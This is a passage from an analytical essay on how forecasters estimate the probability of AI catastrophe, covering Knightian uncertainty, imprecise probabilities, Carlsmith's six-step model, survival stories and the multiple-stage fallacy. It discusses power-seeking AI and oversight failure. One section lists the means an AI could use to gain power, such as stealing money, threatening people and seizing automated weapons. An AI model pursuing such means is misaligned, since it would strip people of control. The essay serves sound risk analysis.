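In Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), Cowen called this reply a gross misrepresentation. He complained that Alexander had ignored his point that AI is coming anyway, his argument about China, and Knightian uncertainty, the kind that nobody can turn into a probability.

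Cowen is right that Alexander left out an important step. Cowen imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land safely. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change in which his readers grew up is ending anyway. He argues that since we face radical uncertainty with or without AI, we may as well get its benefits, and get them before China does.

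This argument might justify going ahead with AI, but it doesn't make catastrophe unlikely. Passengers who have to board one of several planes still want to know which is most likely to crash. The appeal to Knightian uncertainty is also hard to reconcile with Cowen's conclusion that extinction is a distant possibility, because calling it distant requires the kind of probability estimate that Knightian uncertainty rules out.

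Cowen has also asked people who expect catastrophe to produce a formal model. In a comment that Cowen reposted on Marginal Revolution (2023), Richard Ngo, then on OpenAI's governance team, admitted that his colleagues had done too little to set out their arguments in formal papers. But he didn't think a model would be very informative. He aimed to show that the danger is a credible scientific hypothesis, which doesn't require an exact probability. He thought most people who accepted that it is credible would agree that investigating it should be a priority.

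More recently, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen suggests that people worried about AI should spend five or ten thousand dollars a year on put options, which give the holder the right to sell shares at a fixed price and so pay out if the market crashes. The journalist Tom Chivers had said this would be pointless, because he expected AI either to boost the economy enormously or, less probably, to kill everyone. Cowen replies that many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, have frightening intermediate stages when the options would pay. He suspects that people don't buy them because deep down they think "it really won't be that bad".

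These bets are less clearly worth making than he suggests. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% over twenty years gives it about 1.8% a year. If she expects half of such catastrophes to crash the market first, AI adds about 0.9 percentage points to her yearly probability of a crash. Sellers of put options usually charge more than they expect to pay out, and that margin could easily cancel her advantage. She may also have little use for the money if she expects to die soon after receiving it.

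Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* adds that nobody would be left to pay out on a bet on extinction. The commentator Matthew Yglesias (2026) writes in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that most of the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI safety was to buy, and that buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia paid off well. People who expect AI to become very powerful may sensibly bet on its success until it goes wrong. Their lack of put options is therefore weak evidence of what they believe, and even weaker evidence of what will happen.

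### Does total ignorance mean 50%?

Alexander ends his reply by arguing that people who claim to know nothing about a question should answer 50%. His example is whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", since both words are meaningless to us. He says anyone who gives a different probability is using some information and should say what it is. Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, so he doesn't claim total ignorance.

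The rule works for the bloxors because we know nothing at all about the question, including how it relates to other questions. We do know such things about AI. Consider three claims about the year 2200:

- AI has made humanity extinct.
- People are alive but have permanently lost control to AI.
- Neither of these has happened.

Exactly one of the three claims must be true, so their probabilities have to add up to 100%. If we claim total ignorance about each and give it 50%, they add up to 150%. If we give each claim a third instead, the probability of catastrophe is two-thirds, because two of the claims involve catastrophe. But if we ask only whether there will be a catastrophe, the same rule of dividing probability equally gives one-half. This rule has the same defect as the principle of indifference, which made the AI that painted the barn look safe or dangerous depending on how we listed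 its possible goals.

Alexander's objection to the list of a hundred futures applies here too. "Yes" and "no" are a list of two, and they need not be equally likely or equally specific. His rule is still useful in argument for challenging people who plead ignorance and then behave as if the probability were 1%. But it can't justify a 50% probability of catastrophe, and even if it could, that credence would be as fragile as the one about the bent coin.

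### From unpredictable to harmful

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims that even someone who knows a smarter system's final goals cannot predict its exact actions. He has said in interviews that the chance of AI eventually destroying humanity is above 99%.

Yampolskiy's proof, which *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats, essentially applies the argument about Deep Blue to a superintelligence, and it has the same limits. He accepts that forecasts can still be better than random, though he expects them to be especially poor for superintelligence in unfamiliar domains.

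The proof would apply equally to a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure the sick, because nothing in it is about harm. The patients would recover even though no doctor could predict what the superintelligence would prescribe.

Unpredictability implies harm only with further premises, such as that people can keep a superintelligence safe only by predicting what it will do. We often trust experts whose actions we can't predict, such as surgeons, because we have good evidence about their goals and past results. We might have neither kind of evidence about a superintelligence. So unpredictability matters mainly because it removes one way of checking an agent whose goals we don't know.

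The other premise is that an agent we can't check will eventually do something fatal. Yampolskiy has compared a permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual-motion machine, because it would have to run forever without a fatal mistake. If the chance of such a mistake were 1% every year, the chance of at least one would be about 63% after a century and over 99% after five centuries.

This calculation assumes that the yearly risk never falls. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total risk would never exceed 2%. The yearly risk might fall because people learn to build safer systems, or because a superintelligence with good goals protects people from dangerous AIs. It might also rise as AIs become more capable. To justify his figure, Yampolskiy needs a reason to think that the risk will stay high, and his proof doesn't provide one.

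### Risk, uncertainty and future knowledge

If ignorance favours neither safety nor harm, perhaps we should refuse to give a probability at all. The classic source for this view is the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for cases where people can calculate a probability, as with dice, or find one by counting similar cases. For example, the proportion of champagne bottles that burst is steady enough for a champagne maker to treat the loss as an ordinary cost. He used "uncertainty" for decisions such as whether to build a bigger factory, where the circumstances are too unusual for anyone to count similar cases.

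Catastrophe from AI looks much more like the factory than like the champagne. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, written in September 2026, dismisses AI researchers' extinction figures as numbers for things they have no framework to assign probabilities to. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose objections also concern the choice of reference class, say in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that such forecasts are far too unreliable for policy.

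Insurers are wary too. Hindustan Times reports that a body that writes standard terms for the industry released a template in 2026 that excludes damage by generative AI from a wide range of claims. According to the article, the threats are too new for buyers or sellers to price. But insurers also avoid some losses they could estimate, because those losses would hit most of their customers at once, as a flood would if they had insured every house on a street. A failure in a widely used AI system could do the same, so their caution doesn't prove that the risk can't be given a probability.

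Knight accepted that the manufacturer still has to make a decision about his factory and uses an estimate to do so. A credence, understood as the price someone would pay for a bet, doesn't require a collection of similar cases. Knight's distinction therefore shows that nobody can get the probability of catastrophe by counting similar cases, but it leaves open whether someone can have a reasonable degree of belief about it.

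The philosopher Karl Popper had a deeper argument, set out in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). It has three steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational methods what people will discover, because we can't know today what we shall know only tomorrow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history, to the extent that it depends on new knowledge.

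The physicist David Deutsch applied this to the survival of civilisation in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The astronomer Martin Rees had given civilisation about a 50% chance of surviving the twenty-first century. Deutsch objected that survival depends on knowledge people haven't created yet, so we don't know the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. In Russian roulette, by contrast, the player knows how many chambers the gun has. AI fits Deutsch's description well, since the outcome may depend on methods of controlling AI that nobody has invented.

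The second step closely resembles Vinge's Principle, because anyone who could predict a discovery in full detail would already have made it. Broad outcomes may still be predictable in both cases. For example, someone in 1970 could reasonably have expected computers to beat the world chess champion one day without knowing how. Popper himself accepted that economists can predict what will happen under given conditions.

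If Popper is right that nobody can foresee future discoveries, then nobody can count on the ones that would make AI safe arriving in time. Deutsch believes that people with the right knowledge can solve any problem the laws of nature allow them to solve, but he doesn't claim that they are certain to find that knowledge before a disaster. Their argument gives a good reason to distrust precise, resilient probabilities of catastrophe, but no reason to replace them with low ones.

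### Giving a range instead of a number

An imprecise probability is an option between a single number and no number at all. A person can hold a set of probabilities for catastrophe, say everything from 5% to 80%. She considers one event more likely than another only if it is more likely under every probability in the set. So she thinks catastrophe is more likely than rolling double six with two dice, which has a probability of about 3%. She won't say whether it is more or less likely than heads on a fair coin, and she doesn't think the two are equally likely either.

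The main objection comes from an argument about betting that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it won't. They should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 60p for another that pays £1 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they pay £1.20 and get back £1. People are safe from all such bets only if their credences obey the laws of probability.

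This shows what a person's numbers must be like if she is always willing to bet at them, but people can decline to bet. Someone whose range for rain is 5% to 80% can buy the first ticket only for less than 5 pence and sell it only for more than 80 pence. At prices in between she does nothing, and she never has to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose.

In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga found a problem with declining. Suppose her range of 5% to 80% is for heads on the next toss of a bent coin, and she gets two offers, one straight after the other:

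- Bet A wins £15 if the coin lands heads and loses £10 if it lands tails.
- Bet B wins £15 if the coin lands tails and loses £10 if it lands heads.

At a 5% chance of heads, bet A has an expected loss of £8.75, so she may refuse it. At an 80% chance of heads, bet B has an expected loss of £5, so she may refuse that too. But taking both bets guarantees a gain of £5, so refusing both seems irrational.

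Defenders of ranges answer that if she knows both offers are coming, she should judge them together. Taking both is better than refusing both at every probability in her range, so she shouldn't refuse both. If the second offer comes as a surprise, she may miss the £5, but she couldn't have known it was available when she refused the first. The argument therefore limits how people may use a range, but it doesn't show that they need a single number.

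Another objection is that a range replaces one arbitrary number with two. If 42.5% is a guess, then so are 5% and 80%. Anthony DiGiovanni, who defends imprecise beliefs, accepts that the ends of a range are vague, but thinks a range is still less arbitrary than a point. He also rejects taking a weighted average of the probabilities in the range, because the weights would usually be as hard to justify as the single number.

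### Possibilities that nobody has conceived

DiGiovanni's main reason for imprecision is unawareness. We have never thought of many of the possible consequences of our actions, or have thought of them only in very little detail. This is worse than being unsure which of several known outcomes will happen, because we can't assign probabilities to outcomes we haven't thought of.

A forecaster can allow for futures she hasn't thought of by adding an item called "something else", but to find the total probability of catastrophe she has to know how much of that item is catastrophic. Suppose she gives 40% to futures in which people control AI by methods now under discussion, 40% to kinds of catastrophe already described, and 20% to something else. If she can't say how much of the 20% is catastrophic, the total could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The 20% is itself a guess about how much she has failed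 to think of, and a more cautious forecaster would make it larger, which would widen the range.

The forecaster also has trouble using new evidence. If an AI does something surprising in a test, she should shift her beliefs towards the possibilities that made that behaviour most likely. She can estimate how likely the behaviour was under the futures she has described, but not under futures that nobody has imagined.

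Critics reply that this would make every decision impossible. You can't list everything that might happen if you eat a sandwich, yet you don't worry that it will set off a disaster you haven't thought of. DiGiovanni answers that we understand how sandwiches work and have eaten many of them without harm. The critics say that even this assumes the next sandwich will be like the others, and that prediction gets harder gradually, with no point at which it becomes impossible.

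The critics may be right that there is no sharp boundary, but AI that can outthink people is very different from the sandwich. We understand its workings far less well, and nobody has lived through its arrival before. A forecaster can reasonably give a single number for the sandwich and a wide range for the AI.

### What a range changes in practice

A range of 5% to 80% can lead to a different decision than its midpoint of 42.5%. Suppose, for simplicity, that a catastrophe would cause 100 units of harm and that some precaution would certainly prevent it. The precaution is worth up to 42.5 units at the midpoint, 5 at the bottom of the range and 80 at the top. The table compares using the midpoint with two ways of using the whole range. One recommends a choice only if it is better at every probability in the range, and the other prepares for the worst probability.

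| Cost of the precaution | Using the midpoint | Requiring every probability to agree | Preparing for the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| 20 units | Buy | No verdict | Buy |
| 60 units | Don't buy | No verdict | Buy |
| 90 units | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |

Using the range or the midpoint leads to the same decision about very cheap and very expensive precautions. A government could therefore decide to spend 3 units without settling whether the probability is 5% or 80%. At 60 units, a government using the midpoint would reject the precaution, but one that wants protection against the worst case would pay for it.

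A decision based on the midpoint can also change with a small shift in the range. If the precaution costs 43 units, an argument that raises both ends of the range by one percentage point changes the decision from no to yes. Someone who requires every probability in the range to support the same choice still can't decide, because her range is much wider than one percentage point. DiGiovanni suggests that people in this position choose on other grounds, such as moral duties that don't depend on distant consequences. They might also prefer whichever option is easier to reverse.

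Sometimes the size of the risk hardly matters to the decision. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains that he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety because he doesn't know how worried to be and, with so much at stake, wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the risk. He calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives on average. If that means a tenth of a percentage point, they would save the same number whether the probability fell from 80% to 79.9% or from 5% to 4.9%.

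The calculation does require knowing that the work reduces the risk. DiGiovanni gives the example of a pause in AI development, which might give safety researchers time to catch up, or might let less careful developers take the lead. Suppose someone thinks a pause could change the probability of extinction by anything from −10 to +10 percentage points. The midpoint of her range is zero, the same estimate she would give if she were sure the pause would make no difference.

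## How do forecasters turn the argument into a number?

A forecaster can guess the probability outright, or divide the question into smaller ones and multiply the answers. She can ask what would have to go wrong for AI to cause a catastrophe, or what would have to go right for people to avoid one. Both questions are about the same event, so they should lead to the same probability of catastrophe, but often they don't.

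### Six steps to catastrophe

Joe Carlsmith wrote the best-known list of things that would have to go wrong in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. He gives each of six steps a probability of happening by 2070, assuming that all the earlier steps have happened.

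| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
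| 5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that civilisation could realistically have. If permanent loss of control counts as a catastrophe whatever follows, the last step is unnecessary and the total is 5.4%.

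The superior agent matters most at the fifth step. A trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, far less than the loss of the world, and Carlsmith expects frightening accidents to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. The AI systems he considers also need not be as far ahead of people as Stockfish is. Someone certain that the systems would win could replace his 40% for this step with 100%, which would raise the overall probability to 12.8%.

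In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate was now above 10%. Small changes to the individual probabilities can double the total. Multiplying each of the first five by 1.15, which raises 65% to about 75% and 40% to 46%, gives just over 10%. A reader who thinks that progress since 2021 has made the first two steps certain, and who accepts the other four figures, should estimate 9.9%.

Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on the number. His best estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood, and when he tried low and high values for the steps, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also regarded the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity even if nobody had a strong incentive to.

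### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false. They describe four ways this could happen, and a difficulty with each:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. But progress has been fast, and a great deal of money and talent is going into more of it. Millions of AIs that were only as clever as people might also be enough to threaten us.
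- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research. But the whole world would have to agree, while every developer would gain by carrying on.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us. But AIs and people may compete for scarce resources, and people intend to keep AIs under control, which gives the AIs a reason for conflict.
- **Oversight.** People can reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy us. But human overseers and off-switches sometimes fail, and new abilities may arrive before anyone knows how to contain them.

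Cappelen and colleagues compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. Disaster gets through only if every slice fails, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure, each given that the previous slices have failed. They work out several imaginary forecasters' totals, including these:

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
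|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

These totals aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. They cover a few thousand years, and "destroyed" includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. A future in which AIs govern but leave people free in their private lives counts as survival, although it is a catastrophe in the sense used here.

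Cappelen and colleagues also consider somebody who gives each way of surviving a chance between 5% and 25%. They put the resulting chance of destruction at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%, which is 0.75 to the fourth power. They say the strong optimist thinks survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but 6,561 is the ratio between their chances of destruction. The optimist puts the chance of survival at 99.99% and the pessimist puts it at 34%, a ratio of less than three.

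Neither slip affects the main conclusion that the probability of destruction is at least 5%. Cappelen and colleagues argue that anyone who gives the two plateaus together at most an 80% chance can stay below 5% only if they are at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work if the plateaus fail. They find that confidence hard to justify. But the blogger who put the risk at 2.6% was 91% sure that training or better methods would make AI safe. He may be wrong, but showing that would require evidence about AI's goals.

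Cappelen and colleagues add that thinking about survival shifts the burden of proof onto people who dismiss the risk, because they have to explain how humanity survives. This helps expose vague optimism, but it doesn't change the probability, since someone can have good reason to think that one of several things will save us without being able to say which.

### One person with two answers

Suppose a forecaster considers six steps towards catastrophe. Each seems to her a little more likely than not, so she gives each 60%, and the chance of all six comes to about 5%. The next day, she considers the four ways to survive. Each seems unlikely to her, so she gives each 12%, and the chance that all four fail is 0.88⁴, or about 60%.

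She hasn't learned anything overnight. The two sets of answers contradict each other, as we can see by putting them side by side (all the figures are invented):

| What catastrophe requires | Her answer about the step | What her answers about survival imply |
|---|---|---|
| People can build extremely powerful AI | 60% | 88% |
| They don't ban it | 60% | 88% |
| Its goals are dangerous | 60% | 88% |
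| Nobody detects the danger in time | 60% | about 96% |
| Nobody manages to disable it | 60% | about 96% |
| It wins for good | 60% | about 96% |
| Total | 5% | 60% |

The last three steps together make up the failure of oversight, so its probability is the product of their 96% figures, or 88%. On the first day, she put the chance that people would be unable to build such AI at 40%, and on the second day at 12%. To be consistent, she has to decide which figure she believes, for this row and the others. If she settles on 5% as the total, her four ways of surviving need an average chance of about 53% each. If she settles on 60%, the six steps need to average about 92%.

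### Nate Silver and the multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of getting through each. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* reports that by late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

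Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. In his original wording, reproduced in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the main problem is a failure to use conditional probabilities. To estimate Trump's chance of passing a later stage, we have to imagine a world in which he has already passed the earlier ones, and in that world he is probably a stronger candidate than we thought.

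A small model with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Say there was a 90% chance that Trump was an ordinary outsider, who passes each stage 40% of the time, and a 10% chance that he was a very strong candidate, who passes each stage 95% of the time. His chance of passing the first stage is then 45.5%. If we use that figure for all six stages, we get 0.9%. The correct answer is

0.9 × 0.4^6 + 0.1 × 0.95^6 ≈ 7.7%.

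Once he has passed four stages, he is probably the strong candidate, and his chance of passing the other two is about 74%.

The steps towards catastrophe could be linked in the same way. If developers have failed to control AI's goals, and governments have let a trillion dollars of damage happen, people are evidently handling AI badly, and the later steps are more likely than they seem today.

Arbital lists other ways multiplying probabilities can mislead. The outcome may not require every stage, as when Trump won so many delegates that the contested convention Silver had allowed for never took place. People also tend to choose middling probabilities for each stage, so anyone who wants a low final probability can list more stages. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should reason this way.

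That goes too far, because multiplying is correct when every probability is conditional on the earlier steps, and some outcomes do require many things to happen. Carlsmith listed the fallacy's dangers himself. He also redid his calculation with three broader steps, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only a weak check, because he was already used to his six steps and had tried to make his figures agree.

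### The opposite error

The post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the matching mistake for events that can happen in several ways. Suppose somebody lists ten routes to catastrophe, gives each a 10% chance, and treats them as independent. The chance that at least one happens is then 65%. If the right figure for each route is 2%, the total should be only 18%, so overestimating each route by just eight percentage points has made a fairly unlikely event look likely.

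The routes may not be independent either. If all ten require an AI with dangerous goals, and the chance of such an AI is 20%, their combined probability can't exceed 20%, however many such routes we add.

As one step in the argument, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2023) claims that an AI with human-level ability in science and engineering could quickly outperform people, because any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. This is a good reason to be confident that such an AI would pull ahead, provided that each advantage would be enough by itself, but it is not evidence about the AI's goals.

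Listing too few ways to survive raises the estimated chance of catastrophe, just as listing too many routes to disaster does. Someone who thinks of only one way to survive, and gives it a 10% chance, will put the chance of catastrophe at 90%. Soares, for example, has put the chance of catastrophe in our lifetimes above 90% because he thinks people can avoid it only by following a narrow and treacherous course. How narrow that course looks depends partly on how many ways to survive he has thought of.

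Cappelen and colleagues mention a few less obvious ways to survive, such as hostile AIs keeping one another in check, though they treat these as special cases of their four. If their pessimist added a fifth way and gave it a 20% chance of working when the others fail, her probability of catastrophe would fall from 66% to 52%. Adding ways to survive can only lower this probability, so someone who kept inventing them would commit the multiple-stage fallacy.

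### Why a detailed story persuades people

In an example from Joe Biden's presidency, Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* compares two predictions. The first is that Kamala Harris will become the next president, and the second is that Biden will be removed from office and Harris will become president. The second can't be more likely, because Harris becomes president in every future where it is true. She could also become president in other ways, such as by winning an election.

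The longer claim may still feel more likely because it supplies a cause. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations, and this group gave a higher probability on average.

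*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a long story of this kind, in which an AI kills everyone. In *One Extinction Scenario*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the story isn't a prediction. Each choice they made in writing it may be plausible, but the whole path becomes very unlikely as the choices accumulate. If a story has twenty turning points, and each has an 80% chance of going the way they wrote it, the whole story has only about a 1% chance of happening.

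They add that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, because many paths can lead to the same outcome, just as many routes lead to the airport. To test this on a story about AI catastrophe, a reader can ask at each turning point what would happen if events went the other way. If the alternatives also end in catastrophe, the story's low probability doesn't show that catastrophe is unlikely. If most of them avoid it, catastrophe is about as unlikely as the story.

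Yudkowsky and Soares offer alternatives at some points in the story, and all of them end badly. But they chose which alternatives to include, so a careful reader would look for others.

Comparing several stories also helps forecasters notice tradeoffs they would miss with only one in mind. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, points out that a measure that prevents one disaster may make another more likely. For example, restricting powerful AI to governments and trusted companies may keep it away from terrorists, but it also concentrates power.

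### "Say exactly how it would win"

People who doubt the argument often ask exactly how an AI would defeat humanity. Nobody can give the actual sequence of actions, for the same reason that a weak chess player can't predict how Stockfish will checkmate him. Even if every plan we can think of would fail, a superior agent may have a better one.

Some contests can't be won, so we should expect to find no winning plan for them. A lone king can't give checkmate, for example, so nobody can describe how it would. The more likely we would be to find a winning plan if one existed, the more strongly our failure to find one suggests that the contest can't be won.

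Suppose someone is 70% sure that a certain AI would have some way to win. She thinks people would have a 30% chance of finding a convincing plan if a way exists, and no chance if it doesn't. If they search and find nothing, her 70% should fall only to 62%. If people knew the domain so well that they would find an existing plan 90% of the time, it should fall to 19%. So failing to find a plan is strong evidence that the AI has no way to win when we understand the domain thoroughly, or when the AI is only slightly better than we are.

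It is fairer to ask for the broad means by which an AI could gain power, and for evidence that they would work. Carlsmith lists several such means. An AI could steal money or earn it by selling services. It could get people to work for it through pay, persuasion or threats, or it could influence politics. It could take over automated factories or weapons, which are easier for a machine to use than equipment that needs human hands. Copies of it might also coordinate better than groups of people.

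He also describes obstacles. Scientific work can require laboratories, staff and slow physical experiments, and an AI that wants money has to compete for it. Evidence about these means and obstacles can change the probability of the fifth step without anyone predicting what the AI would do.

### What if each step is itself uncertain?

For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates surveyed 42 people interested in the risks of AI. They gave probabilities for a series of steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people). Their average answers multiply to 18.7%. When Bates asked them directly for the chance that such an AI would escape control and cause a catastrophe, the average was 23.2%. In this group, at least, dividing the question into steps lowered the answer only slightly.

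Bates then ran a simulation that used a range of values for each step instead of a single average. The headline result is about 1.6%, and according to the simulation, the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

A simple example shows why the result is so low. Suppose there are five steps, each with a true probability of either 10% or 90%, and we think the two are equally likely. The total risk is high only if all five steps are at 90%, since a single step at 10% lowers it to 7% or less. Of the 32 possible combinations, 26 give a total below 1%, so most of the worlds we might be living in are safe.

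However, the one combination with five high values has a risk of 59%, which pulls the average over all 32 combinations up to 3.1%. We get the same figure by giving each step its average of 50% and multiplying, so the spread doesn't change the overall probability. This holds whenever the uncertainties about the steps are unrelated.

Bates got a much lower figure by using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives small values more influence. A commenter on the essay argued that this is the wrong way to combine possible worlds. If we are equally likely to be in a world where the risk is 1% or one where it is 49%, catastrophe happens in a quarter of all cases. The fair price for a bet is therefore 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives only 9%.

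According to the commenter, the ordinary average of Bates's own simulated forecasts is 9.65%. That is still lower than 18.7%, so other choices in the simulation must also affect the result.

The geometric mean is easier to justify when we combine different people's forecasts of the same event, and Bates's figures began as people's forecasts. Bates replied that the full spread mattered more than either average, and that we should try to find out which kind of world we are in. That advice is sound, but it doesn't make 1.6% the probability we should act on.

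The uncertainties may also be related. If one unknown fact, such as how hard it is to control an AI's goals, makes all five steps 10% likely or all five 90% likely, the average risk rises from 3.1% to about 30%. The same effect occurred in the model of Trump's candidacy, where one hidden fact about him affected every stage.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

So far, the forecaster has assumed that her list of steps is the right way to think about the problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or the arithmetic may contain a mistake.

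They were thinking of very small probabilities, and their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the Earth. As an invented example, suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations has a serious flaw, and the risk in those cases is one in ten thousand. The overall risk is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated figure.

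The same reasoning limits probabilities close to 1. An argument for catastrophe is either sound or unsound. Catastrophe can therefore happen in two ways that exclude each other, and we can add their probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe, if unsound) × P(unsound).

Suppose that catastrophe has a probability of 0.99 if the argument is sound, and that the argument has a 0.7 chance of being sound. We also need a fallback, the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound. It shouldn't be zero, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. With a fallback of 0.1, the total is

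0.99 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.693 + 0.03 ≈ 0.72.

If we have no idea what the fallback should be, we can let it range from 0 to 1, which gives a total between 0.69 and 0.99. The table shows the total for other values, always using 0.99 for the case where the argument is sound.

| Chance that the argument is sound | Fallback 0 | Fallback 0.1 | Fallback 0.5 | Fallback 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
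| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A forecaster may think the probability of catastrophe would be 0.1 if the argument were unsound. To reach 0.95 overall, they have to be about 96% sure that the argument is sound, and few arguments about unprecedented events deserve that much trust.

Reassuring arguments face the same limit. Suppose someone has an argument that the risk is only 1%, and she thinks the argument is 70% likely to be sound. If she would put the risk at 30% were the argument unsound, her overall estimate should be about 10%.

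The formula is easy to misuse. If the 0.99 already includes the forecaster's doubts about the premises, the formula counts those doubts twice. The fallback is also an estimate that may be wrong, and a forecaster who sets it low without giving a reason has assumed much of the answer.

### Long chains of imperfect concepts

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, doubts that the concepts in these arguments are precise enough to support a long chain of reasoning. He compares the arguments to the case for taxing only the value of land. Since nobody can make more land, the tax seems unable to discourage anyone from doing anything useful. But somebody has to measure what the land would be worth without the buildings on it, and that step may make the tax harmful.

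Many early arguments about AI concerned imagined machines unlike today's systems, which learn from huge amounts of data. Sempere thinks some of the old concerns still apply, but he isn't sure which. A system might be very capable without wanting to dominate the world, or without being a brilliant strategist.

He accepts that an arbitrarily capable AI would be very dangerous, but doubts that this tells us much about the systems of the next few decades, whose dangers may first appear in milder forms. He therefore suggests that forecasters ask whether a model is roughly right, and what the probability of catastrophe would be if it weren't. This amounts to using the formula above.

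We can't measure this doubt by just multiplying again, because the concepts may not be independent. If an argument uses five concepts and each has a 90% chance of being good enough, multiplying gives a 59% chance that all five are. But concepts that come from the same picture of AI may well be either all good enough or all inadequate, in which case the chance that all five are good enough could be close to 90%.

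Sempere also worries about who produces the arguments. A small, clever community has spent years making the case that AI is dangerous, while people who find the idea absurd usually spend their time on something else. The case for danger could therefore look stronger than the case against it even if it weren't. Carlsmith had a similar worry about his own report, because most of the people he discussed AI with were already concerned about it.

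This is a reason to give less weight to one side seeming to win the debate, but it doesn't show that the side is wrong. As another member of Samotsvety observed, defenders of evolution also built up large collections of replies to creationists, and they were right.

Sempere thinks giving catastrophe a 70% or 80% chance within our lifetimes is probably a mistake. He estimates about a 40% chance that people will be able to build advanced power-seeking AI by 2070, and about a 10% chance of catastrophe. If both figures refer to the same period, and all of the risk comes from such systems, his estimates imply a 25% chance of catastrophe once people can build them. The equivalent figure from Carlsmith's original estimate is 8%.

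## Can such a probability be justified or checked against a track record?

Carlsmith and Sempere know the same arguments, but their estimates differ by a factor of three on how dangerous power-seeking AI would be once people can build it. Someone choosing between them could ask each for his reasons or check how accurate his earlier forecasts were, as people do when choosing between doctors or weather services.

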